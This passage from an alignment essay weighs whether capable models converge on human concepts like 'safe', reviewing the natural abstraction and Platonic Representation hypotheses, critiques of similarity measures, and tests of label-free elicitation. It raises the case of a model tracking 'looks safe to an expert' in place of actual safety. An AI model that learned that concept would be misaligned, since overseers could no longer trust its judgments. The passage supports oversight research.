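The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect premise 3 to hold even where nobody can check it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2020 that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Burns and colleagues cite him for the idea that neural networks develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to elicit.

A gas illustrates why this might be true. Nobody can follow every molecule, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of the gas's effects on its surroundings. Any learner that has to predict gases therefore benefits from using these quantities, whatever its internal design. If "safe" is like temperature, and "looks safe to an expert after a week" is an arbitrary construction, a capable model should find "safe" the more natural concept.

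There is some evidence that different models learn similar representations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which networks with different random initial parameters developed similar features. Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that more capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process images or text.

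One way to measure how similarly two models represent the same things is to give them 1,000 matched items, such as photographs for one model and their captions for the other. For each item, the experimenters list the ten other items that each model represents most similarly to it, then count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items instead of only the nearest ones.

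Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measures, because scores can rise with model size even when the models have not become more alike. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate the scores expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, agreement on near neighbours still grew with model size after the correction, while the growth in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. The models' representations matched in which items were close to each other, but not in how close those items were.

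Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such results conflict less than they seem to, because each measure sets a different standard for what counts as the same representation. They also find that the training method and objective determine which standards separately trained models reliably meet. Agreement among today's language models may therefore be weak evidence that a future system trained mainly by reinforcement learning would share their representations.

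The surviving agreement on neighbours is also weak support for premise 3, because two models could agree on which ten programs most resemble a given one yet disagree on which of them are safe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a roughly similar gap in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently.

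The same paper found that untrained models were more alike (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It concludes that training makes representations less similar and that much of the similarity comes from the models' common design. However, CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the score for untrained models may partly reflect that inflation.

Even if models converge with one another, the reply holds only if they converge on human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if capable models and brains both approach the true structure of the world, larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely than smaller ones. Even a clear match would be hard to interpret for language models, which might resemble people because they learned from human text. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned chess without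 human games, but the evidence from it is mixed, since it developed some concepts that chess players have and some that they apparently lacked.

The four targets probably differ in how natural they are. A model that predicts the world needs to keep track of what is true, so truth is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. Whether an action follows an instruction depends on what a particular person meant, and whether it is safe depends on what harms people. A learner would have little reason to single out what harms people unless its task involved them. For these two targets, training on human text may be a better reason to expect a model to learn the right concept than the structure of the world is.

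### When the categories do not match

More capable models may instead use concepts that don't match human ones. Christiano and colleagues allow for this in the vault problem, so their honest reporter has to translate the model's concepts into human ones. Burns and colleagues also warn that superhuman models could generalize differently from today's models.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that similar internal structure does not settle what that structure represents. The paper connects this with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a person's mind becomes active when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. It could represent horses and be mistaken about the cow, or it could correctly represent anything that is a horse or looks like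 one. The same ambiguity arises if a feature in a model becomes active for programs that experts have approved. It might represent safety and sometimes be wrong, or represent looking safe and always be right. The paper suggests that answering such questions may require studying how a model uses its representations in tasks.

A model may still be able to learn a human concept when its categories differ from ours. People used the word "jade" for centuries before mineralogists discovered that it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A learner with only the mineralogists' categories could still apply the old word, because anything made of either mineral counts as jade. The difficulty depends on how complicated the translation is. If "safe" corresponds to a combination of three of the model's categories, a few labels might be enough to find it. If it takes thousands of categories, with exceptions,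 the concept has low salience even though the model could in principle express it.

Training a language model to predict how people use words also favors keeping human categories alongside any others the model develops. The reply therefore holds up against the most extreme form of the objection. But the same training makes the concept "what people would call safe" salient too.

There may also be no definite answer to whether the human concept applies in the new cases. Suppose a program harms nobody directly but, over ten years, makes a city's hospitals unable to work without it. People who agree on which short programs are safe might disagree about this one, even if they understood it completely. The assumption that a model extends concepts in ways people would endorse leaves open what the model should do when people would disagree.

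A good method would at least signal that such a case is different. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems, which are right or wrong, with political statements about what ought to be done. They wanted the methods to give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the political statements. Some methods separated right from wrong mathematics well, but every method that didn't use labels for the test questions gave about as confident scores to the politics as to the mathematics.
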